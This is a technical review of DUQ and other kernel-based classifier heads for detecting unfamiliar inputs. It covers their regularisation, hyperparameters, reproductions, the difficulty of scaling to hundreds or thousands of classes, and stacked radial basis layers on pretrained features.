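With κσ² = 0.001, the centroids stop 3.9 length scales apart. A penalty a thousand times weaker increases the distance only to 5.4, so a small penalty is enough and its exact size matters little. But a penalty as strong as κσ² = 10 does harm, because the centroids stop only 0.6 length scales apart and a feature at one centroid has a kernel value of 0.83 for the wrong class.

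Van Amersfoort's code applies weight decay, a standard form of this regularisation, to all the trained weights, with a strength of 0.0005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for Fashion-MNIST. The centroids are not trained weights, but they shrink when the class matrices do, because they are averages of features that have passed through those matrices. Much of weight decay's restraining effect must come from shrinking these matrices, because batch normalisation cancels the effect of the overall size of the weights just before it.

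Gao and Zeng (2021) give a different reason for the regularisation in their student reproduction of DUQ, *Machine Learning (CS282) Final Project*. They say the high value of γ makes convergence hard. In the two-class example, however, the push causes the drift, and γ only sets its speed. The margin loss of Habib Zadeh and colleagues would stop this drift without regularisation because its push is exactly zero beyond M.

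### Length scale, starting values and normalisation

Doubling the class matrices, the centroids and the length scale σ together leaves every kernel value unchanged. Whether σ is too small or too large therefore depends on its size relative to the features at the start of training and to the regularisation that limits their growth.

If σ is too small, the features start many length scales from every centroid. With an exact logarithm, the pull is then so strong that a step can overshoot, because dividing σ by ten multiplies r/σ² by a hundred. In van Amersfoort's code, the limit of 10⁻¹² can instead reduce the pull to almost nothing. Widening the kernel or starting the features and centroids closer together fixes both problems.

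If σ is too large, every kernel value starts near 1. Suppose there are ten classes, σ is 1 and an input is 0.05 from every centroid. The correct centroid pulls the input with a strength of 0.05, while each of the nine wrong centroids pushes it away with a strength of about 40. Pushes from different sides partly cancel, but the pull has almost no influence until the distances have grown roughly twentyfold. Strong regularisation can stop the distances from growing, which leaves the classes with nearly equal kernel values.

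Normalising the features fixes their scale, but the kernel's length scale σ then has to suit that scale. If a network rescales both the projected features and the centroids to length 1 in 512 dimensions, the squared distance between any two of these vectors is at most 4, or 0.0078 per dimension. With DUQ's usual σ of 0.1, every kernel value is then at least 0.68, so the network could neither separate its classes properly nor reject any input at a threshold of 0.5. Batch normalisation inside the extractor is less restrictive. It steadies the features during training, but DUQ applies its class matrices afterwards, and these can still change the scale of the features.

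Training σ would let the network learn the match itself. Van Amersfoort's code for Fashion-MNIST has an option to do this, with a separate length scale for each class, but it is off by default. There is reason for caution, because when Saralajew and colleagues trained widths, some became too small for their components to learn.

*DeepLABNet* (2019) describes similar problems when radial basis functions replace the fixed activation functions inside a network. Random starting values can set every output to zero or make gradients explode, especially when centres lie close together. The paper instead places the starting points along a hockey-stick-shaped curve and solves a linear system for the output coefficients. An extra term in the loss keeps the coefficients balanced during training. DUQ's kernels lack these coefficients, so the result supports careful initialisation in general but does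 not test it for a kernel head.

Training DUQ requires choosing σ, the number of centroid dimensions, γ, the learning rate, the weight decay, the gradient penalty's weight and the starting scales, though Valdenegro-Toro lists only the first two as hyperparameters. Changing one of these settings can make the value chosen for another unsuitable.

### What later users found

Gao and Zeng ran the official code with the published settings, which is the closest check on the stability claim. The table compares their figures with the original averages.

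| Training data, unfamiliar data and penalty weight | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repeated | AUROC, original | AUROC, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST, 0.05 | 92.4% | 92.6% | 0.955 ± 0.007 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN, 0 | 94.2% | 94.1% | 0.861 ± 0.032 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN, 0.5 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 0.927 ± 0.013 | 0.916 |

The accuracies match closely, so training worked. Gao and Zeng consider all their results consistent with the original, although their AUROC for MNIST is about two standard deviations lower. They did not fully reproduce the two moons result, because their network was confident in an area to the right of the crescents that contained no data. They suspected that an unstable gradient penalty was the cause but did not test this.

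The penalty's exact form could affect its stability. The DUQ paper gives the penalty as (g² − 1)², where g is the length of the gradient, but the official code uses (g − 1)². When g is 10, the slope is 3,960 for the paper's formula and 18 for the code's. When g is 0.1, the slopes are about 0.4 and 1.8 in magnitude. The paper's formula therefore gives much larger corrections for steep kernels and weaker ones near collapse. Gao and Zeng used the code, so this difference cannot explain their two moons result.

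Postels and colleagues also trained DUQ successfully on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against SVHN varied by 0.016 between five runs, compared with 0.020 for SNGP and 0.073 for DDU, so DUQ was at least as repeatable as the other two methods. They used a learning rate of 0.01, a fifth of the original, and no gradient penalty, so this is evidence about the kernel head and its centroids, not the full method.

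*Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021) varied the number of training images per class in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. DUQ's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, was unstable at some training-set sizes. DUQ was also much less confident when it had few images per class, as it should be. An unstable calibration error does not mean that training failed to converge. Calibration is also a demanding test for kernel values because they are not probabilities.

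Postels and colleagues report that DUQ did not converge on semantic segmentation of street scenes, where a network assigns one of only about 20 classes to every pixel. They attribute DUQ's failure on a dataset with 100 classes to noisy centroid averages, but give no separate explanation for this one. Noisy centroids are a possible cause here too. A shortage of examples seems less likely because every pixel is labelled, but neighbouring pixels are so alike that they add little independent information, and a rare class may be missing from many batches.

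## Scaling to hundreds or thousands of classes

Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that DUQ scales well to large datasets, but all their image experiments had ten classes. Others had trouble training it on 100 or 1,000 classes, and the best-known accuracy figure for DUQ on 100 classes probably comes from a different head. Some of the difficulty arises because more classes mean a larger head, fewer images per class in each batch, and more wrong centroids that each image must be kept away from.

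### The size of the head

DUQ's ResNet-18 produces 512 features, and its CIFAR-10 centroids also have 512 dimensions, so each class's weight matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries. The table compares the number of trained weights in three output heads.

| Head | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ, one matrix per class | 2.6 million | 26 million | 262 million |
| Kernel head with one shared matrix | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
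| Linear head | 5,130 | 51,300 | 513,000 |

Both kernel heads also store a 512-number centroid for each class. ResNet-18's feature extractor has about 11 million weights, so with 1,000 classes DUQ's head would be more than 20 times as large.

ResNet-50, a common choice for ImageNet, produces 2,048 features. With 512-dimensional centroids, 1,000 class matrices would hold 1.05 billion weights. At four bytes each, the weights, their gradients and one set of momentum values take 12.6 gigabytes, not counting the rest of the network.

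### How many images each centroid averages

The next table assumes random batches of 128 images, equally common classes and γ = 0.999. The fourth column is the number of equally weighted images whose average would vary as much as the centroid does. The last column compares that variation with the spread of the class.

| Classes | Images of a class per batch | Batches without the class | Images effectively averaged | Random variation of the centroid |
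|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.0001% | 25,600 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.28 | 28% | 2,560 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.128 | 88% | 256 | 6.3% |

Batches that contain no images of a class do little harm by themselves. With 1,000 classes, a class last appeared about seven batches ago on average, while the images in its running average have a mean age of about 1,000 batches. That age is the same for any number of classes, because DUQ shrinks the stored count and sum in every batch, whether or not the class appears.

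Raising γ to reduce the noise makes the centroids stale. To return the variation to 0.6% with 1,000 classes, γ would have to be 0.99999. The images in the average would then be about 100,000 batches old, or ten passes through ImageNet. If the features move by 0.0001 per batch, as in the earlier example, the centroid would lag behind them by 10, which is 100 length scales when σ is 0.1. The starting values also need adjusting. With 100 classes and the CIFAR-10 code's starting count of 13, the random starting point would still make up 17% of each centroid after ten passes through the data, compared with 2% for ten classes.

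### One pull against hundreds of pushes

For each image, the one-versus-rest loss has one term that pulls the features toward a centroid and C − 1 terms that push them away from the others, where C is the number of classes. Early in training, the network can't tell the classes apart, so suppose all the kernel values equal K. Ignoring direction, the pushes together are then stronger than the pull by a factor of

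(C − 1) K / (1 − K)

At K = 0.5, this is 9 for ten classes and 999 for 1,000 classes. But the pushes weaken as the distances grow, and the two sides balance at K = 1/C.

| Classes | Kernel value at balance | Distance from every centroid | Loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.1σ | 3.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.0σ | 5.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.7σ | 7.91 |

The imbalance is therefore self-limiting. Multiplying the number of classes by a hundred moves the features less than twice as far out, and at a distance of 3.7 length scales the logarithmic loss still pulls them back at full strength.

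A less obvious imbalance arises because van Amersfoort's code divides the classification loss by the number of classes but leaves the gradient penalty and the weight decay unchanged. With ten classes, the divided loss at balance is 0.33, and the penalty adds 0.5 for a constant output if λ is 0.5. With 1,000 classes, the divided loss is 0.008 and the penalty still adds 0.5, so satisfying the penalty can reduce the total loss far more than classifying the images can. Weight decay also becomes 100 times stronger relative to the classification loss. In the earlier two-class example, strengthening the regularisation that much would leave the centroids 2.5 length scales apart instead of 3.9. Using the published settings on ImageNet would therefore require reducing both the gradient penalty and the weight decay.

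### Room for the centroids

Suppose all the centroids share one space and an image lies on its class's centroid. If every other centroid is at distance D, the wrong classes add about (C − 1) exp(−D²/2σ²) to the loss. Keeping this below 0.01 requires a distance of 3.7σ for ten classes and 4.8σ for 1,000.

Whether 1,000 centroids fit that far apart depends on the number of dimensions. The table gives the largest coordinate needed to keep every pair at least 4.8σ apart, using DUQ's distance per dimension.

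| Dimensions | Arrangement | Largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Square grid, 32 by 32 | 105σ |
| 10 | Corners of a cube | 7.6σ |
| 512 | Random codes of plus and minus one value, as in LeNet-5 | 3.8σ |

In two dimensions, weight decay would oppose such large values. In 512 there is plenty of room.

Crowding also affects rejection, because an unfamiliar input is more likely to land near a centroid when there are many. With 1,000 random centroids on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a random point on the sphere is typically 0.57 from the nearest centroid, compared with 1.02 with only ten. In 512 dimensions, it is typically 1.31 from the nearest of 1,000, close to the 1.41 between two points at right angles.

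DUQ's class matrices give each centroid its own projected space, so the calculation applies to its features instead of its centroids. With 512 features, crowding is unlikely to be the reason DUQ fails to train, but it could become a problem if someone reduces the number of dimensions to use fewer weights.

### Attempts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its one-versus-rest objective did not converge. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* reports the same failure with a ResNet-50 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty. Postels and colleagues attributed a failure on 100 classes to noisy centroid averages.

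A table in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced SNGP, seems to contradict all three. It lists DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 78.5%, averaged over ten runs, compared with 79.8% for a softmax network. The paper's list of methods describes DUQ's output layer as a radial basis function, but its discussion of the results counts DUQ among the methods built on a Gaussian process layer.

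The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), explains that radial basis function networks are hard to optimise and to scale to many classes, such as those of CIFAR-100. Its experiments therefore keep DUQ's gradient penalty but replace the kernel head with SNGP's Gaussian process layer, a combination it calls DUQ-GP. The 78.5% from 2020 probably came from a similar hybrid. If so, it is not evidence that DUQ's kernel head can learn 100 classes.

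The table sets out which combinations trained.

| Source | Head | Constraint | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Kernel | Gradient penalty | Did not converge | – |
| *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* | Kernel | Gradient penalty | No usable model | No usable model |
| *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* | Kernel | Spectral normalisation | Trained after tuning | Trained after tuning |
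| *A Simple Approach* | Gaussian process | Gradient penalty | 79.7% accuracy | Left out |

The failures occurred when the kernel head and the gradient penalty were used together, and neither prevents training by itself. This fits the calculation above, in which the penalty comes to outweigh the divided classification loss, but none of these papers tested that explanation. Noisy centroids are a weaker explanation for 100 classes, at least with large batches and a slow average. The 2.0% variation in the table equals that of ten classes with γ = 0.99, which is within the range van Amersfoort and colleagues usually use.

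The penalty can reduce performance even when training succeeds. On CIFAR-100, DUQ-GP had an accuracy of 79.7% and an AUROC against SVHN of 0.777. An unconstrained network with a Gaussian process head, which differs mainly in lacking the penalty, had 80.3% and 0.835. One possible explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that forcing the gradient of a residual layer x + g(x) to have length 1 can drive g toward zero, so that the layer merely copies its input. But DUQ constrains the gradient of the summed kernel values, not of each layer, so this explanation applies to it indirectly at best.

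Mucsányi and colleagues cite memory and stability problems on ImageNet but don't name a cause. They used a ResNet-50 and RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, which have 11 gigabytes of memory each. If their version kept a full matrix for every class, the 12.6 gigabytes calculated above would not have fitted on one card. The 2022 SNGP paper omits DUQ from its ImageNet results because methods such as DUQ and IsoMax tended to constrain the network too much and made it less accurate than a softmax network.

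*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* reports detection results for DUQ with spectral normalisation on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet that tend to fool classifiers. The last row is the paper's own method, which scores an input by comparing its features with those of individual training images.

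| Method | AUROC, ImageNet-R | AUROC, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.844 | 0.519 |
| DDU | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| DUQ head on a pretrained extractor | 0.574 | 0.673 |
| DUQ, whole network trained | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| Nonparametric method | 0.995 | 0.824 |

DUQ is close to DDU here and well ahead of the ensemble on ImageNet-O, so a kernel head trained on 1,000 classes can be useful. Training the whole network helped on both datasets, especially on ImageNet-R. But results for the same method vary a lot between papers. Mukhoti and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, report an AUROC of only 0.594 for DDU on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

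### Gaussian process heads

An output layer based on distances can scale to 1,000 classes with almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, SNGP classified 76.1% of images correctly with a calibration error of 0.013, compared with 76.2% and 0.032 for a softmax network.

SNGP converts the features h into a list of 1,024 numbers proportional to cos(Wh + b), where W is a fixed random matrix and b is a vector of random offsets. The dot product of two inputs' lists approximates the Gaussian kernel between them. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, so 1,000 classes need about a million trained weights and no centroid updates, and ordinary softmax training can fit the weights. In Liu and colleagues' original version, each class also has a 1,024 by 1,024 covariance matrix. A thousand of these would contain 1.05 billion numbers, exactly as many as DUQ's matrices do on a ResNet-50,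 but SNGP calculates them in the last pass through the data instead of learning them by gradient descent.

In an exact Gaussian process, all the class scores tend to 0 far from the training data. Softmax turns them into 1/C for each class and so loses their overall level. Liu and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty with

u = C / (C + Σ_k exp(s_k))

where s_k is the score of class k. With 100 classes, an input with all scores at 0 gets 0.5. An input with one score of 10 gets 0.005, and an ambiguous input with two scores of 10 gets 0.002. This measure does respond when every class scores low. It raised SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960, with the largest softmax probability, to 0.984.

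*Improving Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Classification and Regression* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the first version of their paper on feature collapse, uses a different approximation, based on learned reference points called inducing points. These resemble DUQ's centroids but do not belong to particular classes. Their starting positions come from K-means on the features, and the starting length scale is the average distance between features. According to the paper, the model remains stable with any number of inducing points. However, its image experiments used CIFAR-10, where ten points were enough, so they do not test this claim on hundreds of classes. The 2022 SNGP paper describes such models as too computationally demanding for ImageNet.

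### Changes that keep a separate score for each class

The simplest way to reduce the number of weights is to share one projection among all the classes, or to compare the features with the centroids directly. An input can still score low for every class, because each class's kernel value depends on the distance to its own centroid. The drawback is that a class can no longer ignore a feature that another class needs, as in the example of cars and stop signs. Giving each class its own 512 feature weights would solve the problem in that example, and 1,000 classes would need 512,000 weights instead of 262 million.

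Fixing the centroids in advance removes the noise, the lag and the starting-count problem. It also keeps absolute distances, so an input can still be far from every class. Miller and colleagues' anchors use one output dimension per class, which gives equal spacing but needs 1,000 outputs for 1,000 classes. By the calculation above, random codes in 512 dimensions are nearly as well spaced. Miller and colleagues found an advantage for fixed centroids on a benchmark with at most 20 known classes, so it may not carry over to 1,000.

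Rescaling all features and centroids to length 1 stops them from drifting outward and makes it easier to choose a single length scale. A feature vector that points away from every centroid can still have low kernel values for all classes. However, rescaling removes information about the vector's original length, so an input with features a thousand times too large gets the same score as a typical input whose features point in the same direction. The score also can't reflect weak features, which are a common sign of an unfamiliar image.

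Computing only some of the pushes also saves computation. For each image, training would use the correct class and, say, 20 randomly chosen wrong ones, which reduces 1,000 projections to 21. Mikolov and colleagues used this kind of sampling in 2013 to train word vectors for vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words. Their outputs were also separate yes-or-no scores, though based on dot products instead of distances.

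A kernel head that pushes each image away from a random 20 of the 999 wrong centroids would need to weight those pushes by 999/20, or about 50, to keep the same loss on average. Without the weights, ambiguous inputs would look certain. Suppose half of the inputs of some kind are labelled A and half B. A's kernel value gets a target of 1 for the first half, but a target of 0 for only 2% of the second, so the value that minimizes the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.98. With the weights, the loss is right on average but noisy, because the wrong class that most resembles an image appears in only 2% of its samples. Choosing the 20 nearest wrong centroids would be more useful than sampling at random, but the head would have to find them first.

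### Losses that normalise across classes

The other way to handle many classes is to train on probabilities that sum to 1 instead of separate yes-or-no scores. The loss's total push on the wrong classes then equals its pull on the correct one, whether there are nine wrong classes or 999.

Isotropy maximisation (IsoMax), by Macêdo and colleagues, applies softmax to negative distances that are not squared:

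p_c = exp(−E d_c) / Σ_k exp(−E d_k)

Here d_c is the distance to a learned prototype. The constant E is 10 during training and is lowered to 1 in use, which makes the network's output less confident. With prototypes at −1 and +1, inputs at 1 and at 10 are both 2 units closer to the prototype at +1 than to the other, so both get a probability of 0.88 for its class. The input at 10 is far from both prototypes, which can't be seen from the probabilities but can be seen from the smallest distance, which is 9 for that input and 0 for the input at 1.

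A later variant, IsoMax+, also rescales the features and prototypes to length 1 and learns an overall scale for the distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* compares IsoMax+ with softmax on a Wide-ResNet, scoring both by the largest probability and averaging ten runs. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 for those trained on CIFAR-100.

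| Training data and loss | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ | 95.6% | 0.525 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100, IsoMax+ | 77.3% | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.786 |

With ten classes, IsoMax+ detected unfamiliar images better than softmax and was about as accurate. With 100 classes, it was worse than softmax on every measure. It did train, unlike DUQ, so normalising across classes seems to solve the convergence problem but doesn't guarantee good results.

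The large calibration errors come from underconfidence. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.3%, but the average confidence must have been only about 0.11. Dropping E explains most of this. Suppose an input lies on its prototype, the other prototypes are at right angles to it, and the learned scale is 1. Without E, its probability is 0.31 with ten classes and 0.04 with 100. With E, during training, it was above 0.999 in both cases. A rejection threshold on this probability would therefore have to change with the number of classes. The comparison may also understate IsoMax+, because Macêdo and colleagues later found that the smallest distance detects unfamiliar inputs better than the largest probability. But in IsoMax+ that distance still ignores the length of the features.

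Harmonic loss, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the exponential with a power m of the distance:

p_c = d_c^−m / Σ_k d_k^−m

Baek and colleagues, who wanted weights that people can interpret, used the loss to train a language model the size of GPT-2. The model's output layer chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the loss can handle far more classes than ImageNet has.

The power m has to be large when there are many classes. If 999 wrong prototypes are at distance 1, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class requires the input to be within 0.01 of the correct prototype with m = 2, but within 0.72 with m = 28. Far from the prototypes, the ratio between any two distances tends to 1, so every probability tends to 1/C, unlike in IsoMax. A large power delays this loss of confidence. With prototypes at −1 and +1 and m = 28, the higher probability is still 0.996 at 10 and 0.64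 at 100, and falls to 0.51 only at 1,000.

Harmonic loss allows every class to score as low as 1/C, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes, but only for an input extremely far from the prototypes. The distance to the nearest prototype is a more direct score for rejection, but harmonic loss does not train it as DUQ's loss does, because multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. A familiar input can be correctly classified with near certainty while lying far from its prototype, so a distance threshold would need an extra loss term that pulls features toward their prototypes, like the one in convolutional prototype learning.

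## Stacked radial basis layers on pretrained features

Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a kernel head on 1,000 classes without DUQ's class matrices, moving averages or gradient penalty. Their head has several kernel layers and sits on a feature extractor that was trained earlier on other data and then frozen. It detected unfamiliar images better than the largest softmax probability did in every comparison. With the best features they tried, however, simply measuring the distance to one stored prototype per class worked even better.

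### Why stacking loses the distance

In theory, one layer of kernels can approximate any continuous function, which is one reason researchers seldom stacked them. Wurzberger and Schwenker (2024), in *Learning in Deep Radial Basis Function Networks*, showed that stacks can be trained. They placed the centres of each layer with k-means, then adjusted all the weights together by gradient descent. Their networks end in a linear layer and a softmax.

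Khanna and colleagues started from this design. Each of their hidden layers takes a vector z, computes a kernel value for each centroid c_j, and adds up learned vectors a_j in proportion to those values:

s_j = exp(−β_j ‖z − c_j‖²)

output = Σ_j a_j s_j

The inverse width β_j equals 1/(2σ²) in the earlier notation, so a small β_j means a wide kernel. The last layer has one centroid per class and returns the kernel values themselves. Training uses the same one-versus-rest loss as DUQ, but gradient descent also moves the centroids.

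An input far from all the centroids in a hidden layer has kernel values near 0, so the layer's output is close to the zero vector. The next layer can have a centroid at the zero vector. Suppose class A's inputs lie at 0 and class B's at 4. The first layer has one centroid at 0, with β = 1 and a = 1, so its output is exp(−x²). The last layer has β = 5, with A's centroid at 1 and B's at 0.

| Input | First-layer output | Output for A | Output for B |
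|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (class A) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 4 (class B) | 0.0000001 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 100 (unfamiliar) | 0 | 0.007 | 1.00 |

The network classifies both classes almost perfectly, with a training loss close to zero. But it has learned B only as "not near A", so it assigns an input at 100 to B with complete confidence. Saralajew and colleagues' network can fail in the same way when the absence of a component counts as evidence for a class.

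Khanna and colleagues report that ordinary training does lead to this solution. With C classes, the network places centroids near only C − 1 of them and maps the remaining class, which they call a zero-mapped class, to the zero vector. On a dataset of four crescents in a plane, the network assigned points far from all four crescents to one class with high confidence.

### The depression mechanism

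Their remedy is to record how close the input was to the centroids in each layer and pass this number forward. They call it the depression. It starts at D₀ = 1, and layer ℓ updates it to

D_ℓ = (largest s_j in layer ℓ) × min(ρ D_{ℓ−1}, 1)

Every layer, including the last, also multiplies its kernel values by min(ρ D_{ℓ−1}, 1). An input that is far from every centroid in one layer therefore gets small kernel values in all later layers, including the class outputs.

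The constant ρ is slightly above 1 and offsets small losses for familiar inputs. If an input's largest kernel value is 0.9 in each of three hidden layers, the factor on the class outputs would be 0.73 without this constant. It is 0.84 with ρ = 1.05, the example value in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, and 0.97 with ρ = 1.1, the default in the paper's supplementary code. Distant inputs gain almost nothing because ρ multiplies kernel values that are close to zero.

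In the two-layer example, the depression gives the zero-mapped solution a high loss. For an input at 4, the largest first-layer kernel value is 0.0000001, so B's output falls from 1 to about 0.0000001 and the loss on that input rises from almost 0 to 16. Either a new first-layer centroid at 4 or a single very wide kernel would remove this loss. Khanna and colleagues found that training produced at least one such wide kernel in every layer. The table compares the options, with ρ = 1.05. The added kernels have a = 0, so they affect only the depression. The wide kernel is centred at 0 and has β = 0.00001.

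| First-layer kernels | Output for B at 4 | Output for B at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| One at 0, one at 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One at 0, one very wide | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One at 0, one very wide, with the width factor | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The second and third rows fit the training data equally well, and only an unfamiliar input reveals the difference. To rule out the third, Khanna and colleagues borrowed a property of the Gaussian density, whose peak gets lower as it gets wider. Multiplying each kernel value by β_j made training unstable, so they used the ratio of β_j to its starting value:

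s_j = (β_j / β_j,start) exp(−β_j ‖z − c_j‖²)

This factor is 1 at the start of training. For the wide kernel in the example it is 0.00001, so the kernel no longer helps. However, the factor penalises only widening relative to the start, so the formula does not narrow kernels that are already too wide after initialisation.

With both changes, the network trained on the four crescents was confident only near the data.

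### Vanishing gradients

The depression makes deep stacks hard to train because every layer multiplies by a number usually between 0 and 1. Khanna and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradients of sigmoid networks.

This effect may be severe at the starting widths. The method initially sets β to 4/d², where d is roughly the 95th percentile of the distances between inputs in a first batch and their nearest centroids. An input at distance d therefore starts with a kernel value of exp(−4), or 0.018. In high-dimensional data most of these distances are similar, so many inputs may start only slightly above that value. If the largest kernel value is 0.05 in each of three hidden layers, the factor on the class outputs is about 0.00014.

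The logarithm in the loss prevents part of the problem by turning this product into a sum, which preserves the pull toward the nearest centroid in each layer. But the layers multiply their features by the same shrinking factor, and the gradients that pass back through those features shrink too.

Khanna and colleagues trained a four-layer network on raw MNIST pixels, with 200 centroids in each hidden layer. It classified more than 97.5% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.4% for the two-stage kernel network of LeCun and colleagues in 1998. Its AUROC for distinguishing MNIST digits from unfamiliar images was 0.95, both for images of clothing and for handwritten Japanese characters. Khanna and colleagues consider this competitive with the best detectors but not better. Their layers have no convolutions, and vanishing gradients prevented the researchers from adding more layers, so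 they used pretrained networks to extract features from harder images.

### Results from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K

The three kinds of frozen extractor were ResNets trained to classify ImageNet photographs, CLIP models trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 models trained on images without labels. The head had four layers with 50 centroids in each hidden layer, or five layers for ImageNet-1K, the full set of 1,000 classes.

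The table gives AUROCs with DINOv2 features, first for near and then for far unfamiliar images. The prototype score is the Euclidean distance to a stored prototype of the class. The relative Mahalanobis score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

| Known classes | Largest softmax probability | Stacked kernels | Prototype distance | Relative Mahalanobis |
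|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 / 0.903 | 0.960 / 0.976 | 0.976 / 0.987 | 0.983 / 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.892 / 0.932 | 0.949 / 0.964 | 0.952 / 0.975 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.791 / 0.863 | 0.902 / 0.968 | 0.926 / 0.978 | 0.948 / 0.989 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.678 / 0.730 | 0.788 / 0.926 | 0.836 / 0.941 | 0.838 / 0.963 |

The kernel head trained successfully on 1,000 classes, where DUQ often failed. It was 78.6% accurate there, compared with 77.9% for the softmax head, but 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the softmax head on CIFAR-100. Freezing the extractor probably helped, since the centroids no longer have to follow changing features. With DINOv2's 768 features and 1,000 classes, the kernel head needs about 175,000 weights, compared with 769,000 for a linear head.

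Using only 50 centroids in the first layer may limit rejection. Each centroid has to cover about 20 ImageNet classes on average, so an unfamiliar object that falls among those classes can keep a high depression value, which means the head treats it as familiar.

The softmax column is a weak baseline. With DINOv2 features, softmax had a false positive rate of exactly 100% in seven of the eight comparisons, at a threshold meant to classify 95% of one group correctly. This suggests that many probabilities had rounded to 1, so no threshold could separate those images. GEN, a score that also uses the small probabilities from the same softmax head, raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.867 to 0.970, slightly above the kernel head. On ImageNet-1K, GEN's AUROC was only 0.702 near and 0.752 far, so rounding alone does not explain the kernel head's lead there.

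### How much comes from the features

The next table keeps the stacked kernel head and changes the extractor.

| Known classes | ResNet | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 / 0.900 | 0.958 / 0.985 | 0.960 / 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.773 / 0.805 | 0.865 / 0.960 | 0.892 / 0.932 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.810 / 0.891 | 0.851 / 0.948 | 0.902 / 0.968 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.743 / 0.866 | 0.720 / 0.885 | 0.788 / 0.926 |

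The features and the head both contributed to the gains. For near images on CIFAR-100, changing from ResNet to DINOv2 features added 0.119, and changing from softmax to the kernel head on DINOv2 features added 0.053. For far images on ImageNet-1K, the features added 0.060 and the head added 0.196. The ResNets had trained on ImageNet's classes, which may be why they trail DINOv2 by less on that dataset.

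Khanna and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the head, using CLIP features and CIFAR-10. Adding layers lowered the AUROC of an ordinary ReLU head and slightly raised that of the kernel head. They suggest that an ordinary head can collapse unfamiliar inputs onto the known classes even when the features below it are good. The kernel head's gain was small, and if one layer does nearly as well as four, stacking adds little to good frozen features, and a single kernel layer needs no depression mechanism. These results come from only one dataset and one feature extractor.

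They chose large pretrained models because they expected less feature collapse from models trained on far more data and without a classification loss. They call this a hypothesis and say they found no study comprehensive enough to confirm or refute it. The strong results of the prototype and Mahalanobis scores are consistent with it, but the extractors differ in size and design as well as in training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

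Yang and colleagues' comparison of frozen and fine-tuned features is a closer test. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on datasets from a single domain lowered the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score from 0.996 to 0.910 for images from other domains, as the hypothesis predicts, but raised it from 0.651 to 0.758 for unfamiliar classes in the same domain. DINOv2's pretraining data might have included images from those other domains, so Yang and colleagues also tested it on two specialised medical domains, and it separated chest X-rays from colon tissue almost perfectly.

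Pretrained features also have weaknesses. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 clearly beat ImageNet-trained features when ImageNet-1K is the known set, but that DINOv2 still performs poorly on some categories. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that in many pretrained models, inputs with short feature vectors also get small Mahalanobis distances, so some artificial test images that should be easy to reject are scored as familiar. The paper proposes rescaling all feature vectors to the same length. Unfamiliar natural photographs tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, the opposite of the pattern that reciprocal points rely on.

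### Kernel layers in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised methods train a feature extractor without labels, for example by teaching it to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Researchers usually add a small projection head on top of the extractor during training and discard it afterwards. In *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026) replaced this head with alternating linear and kernel layers.

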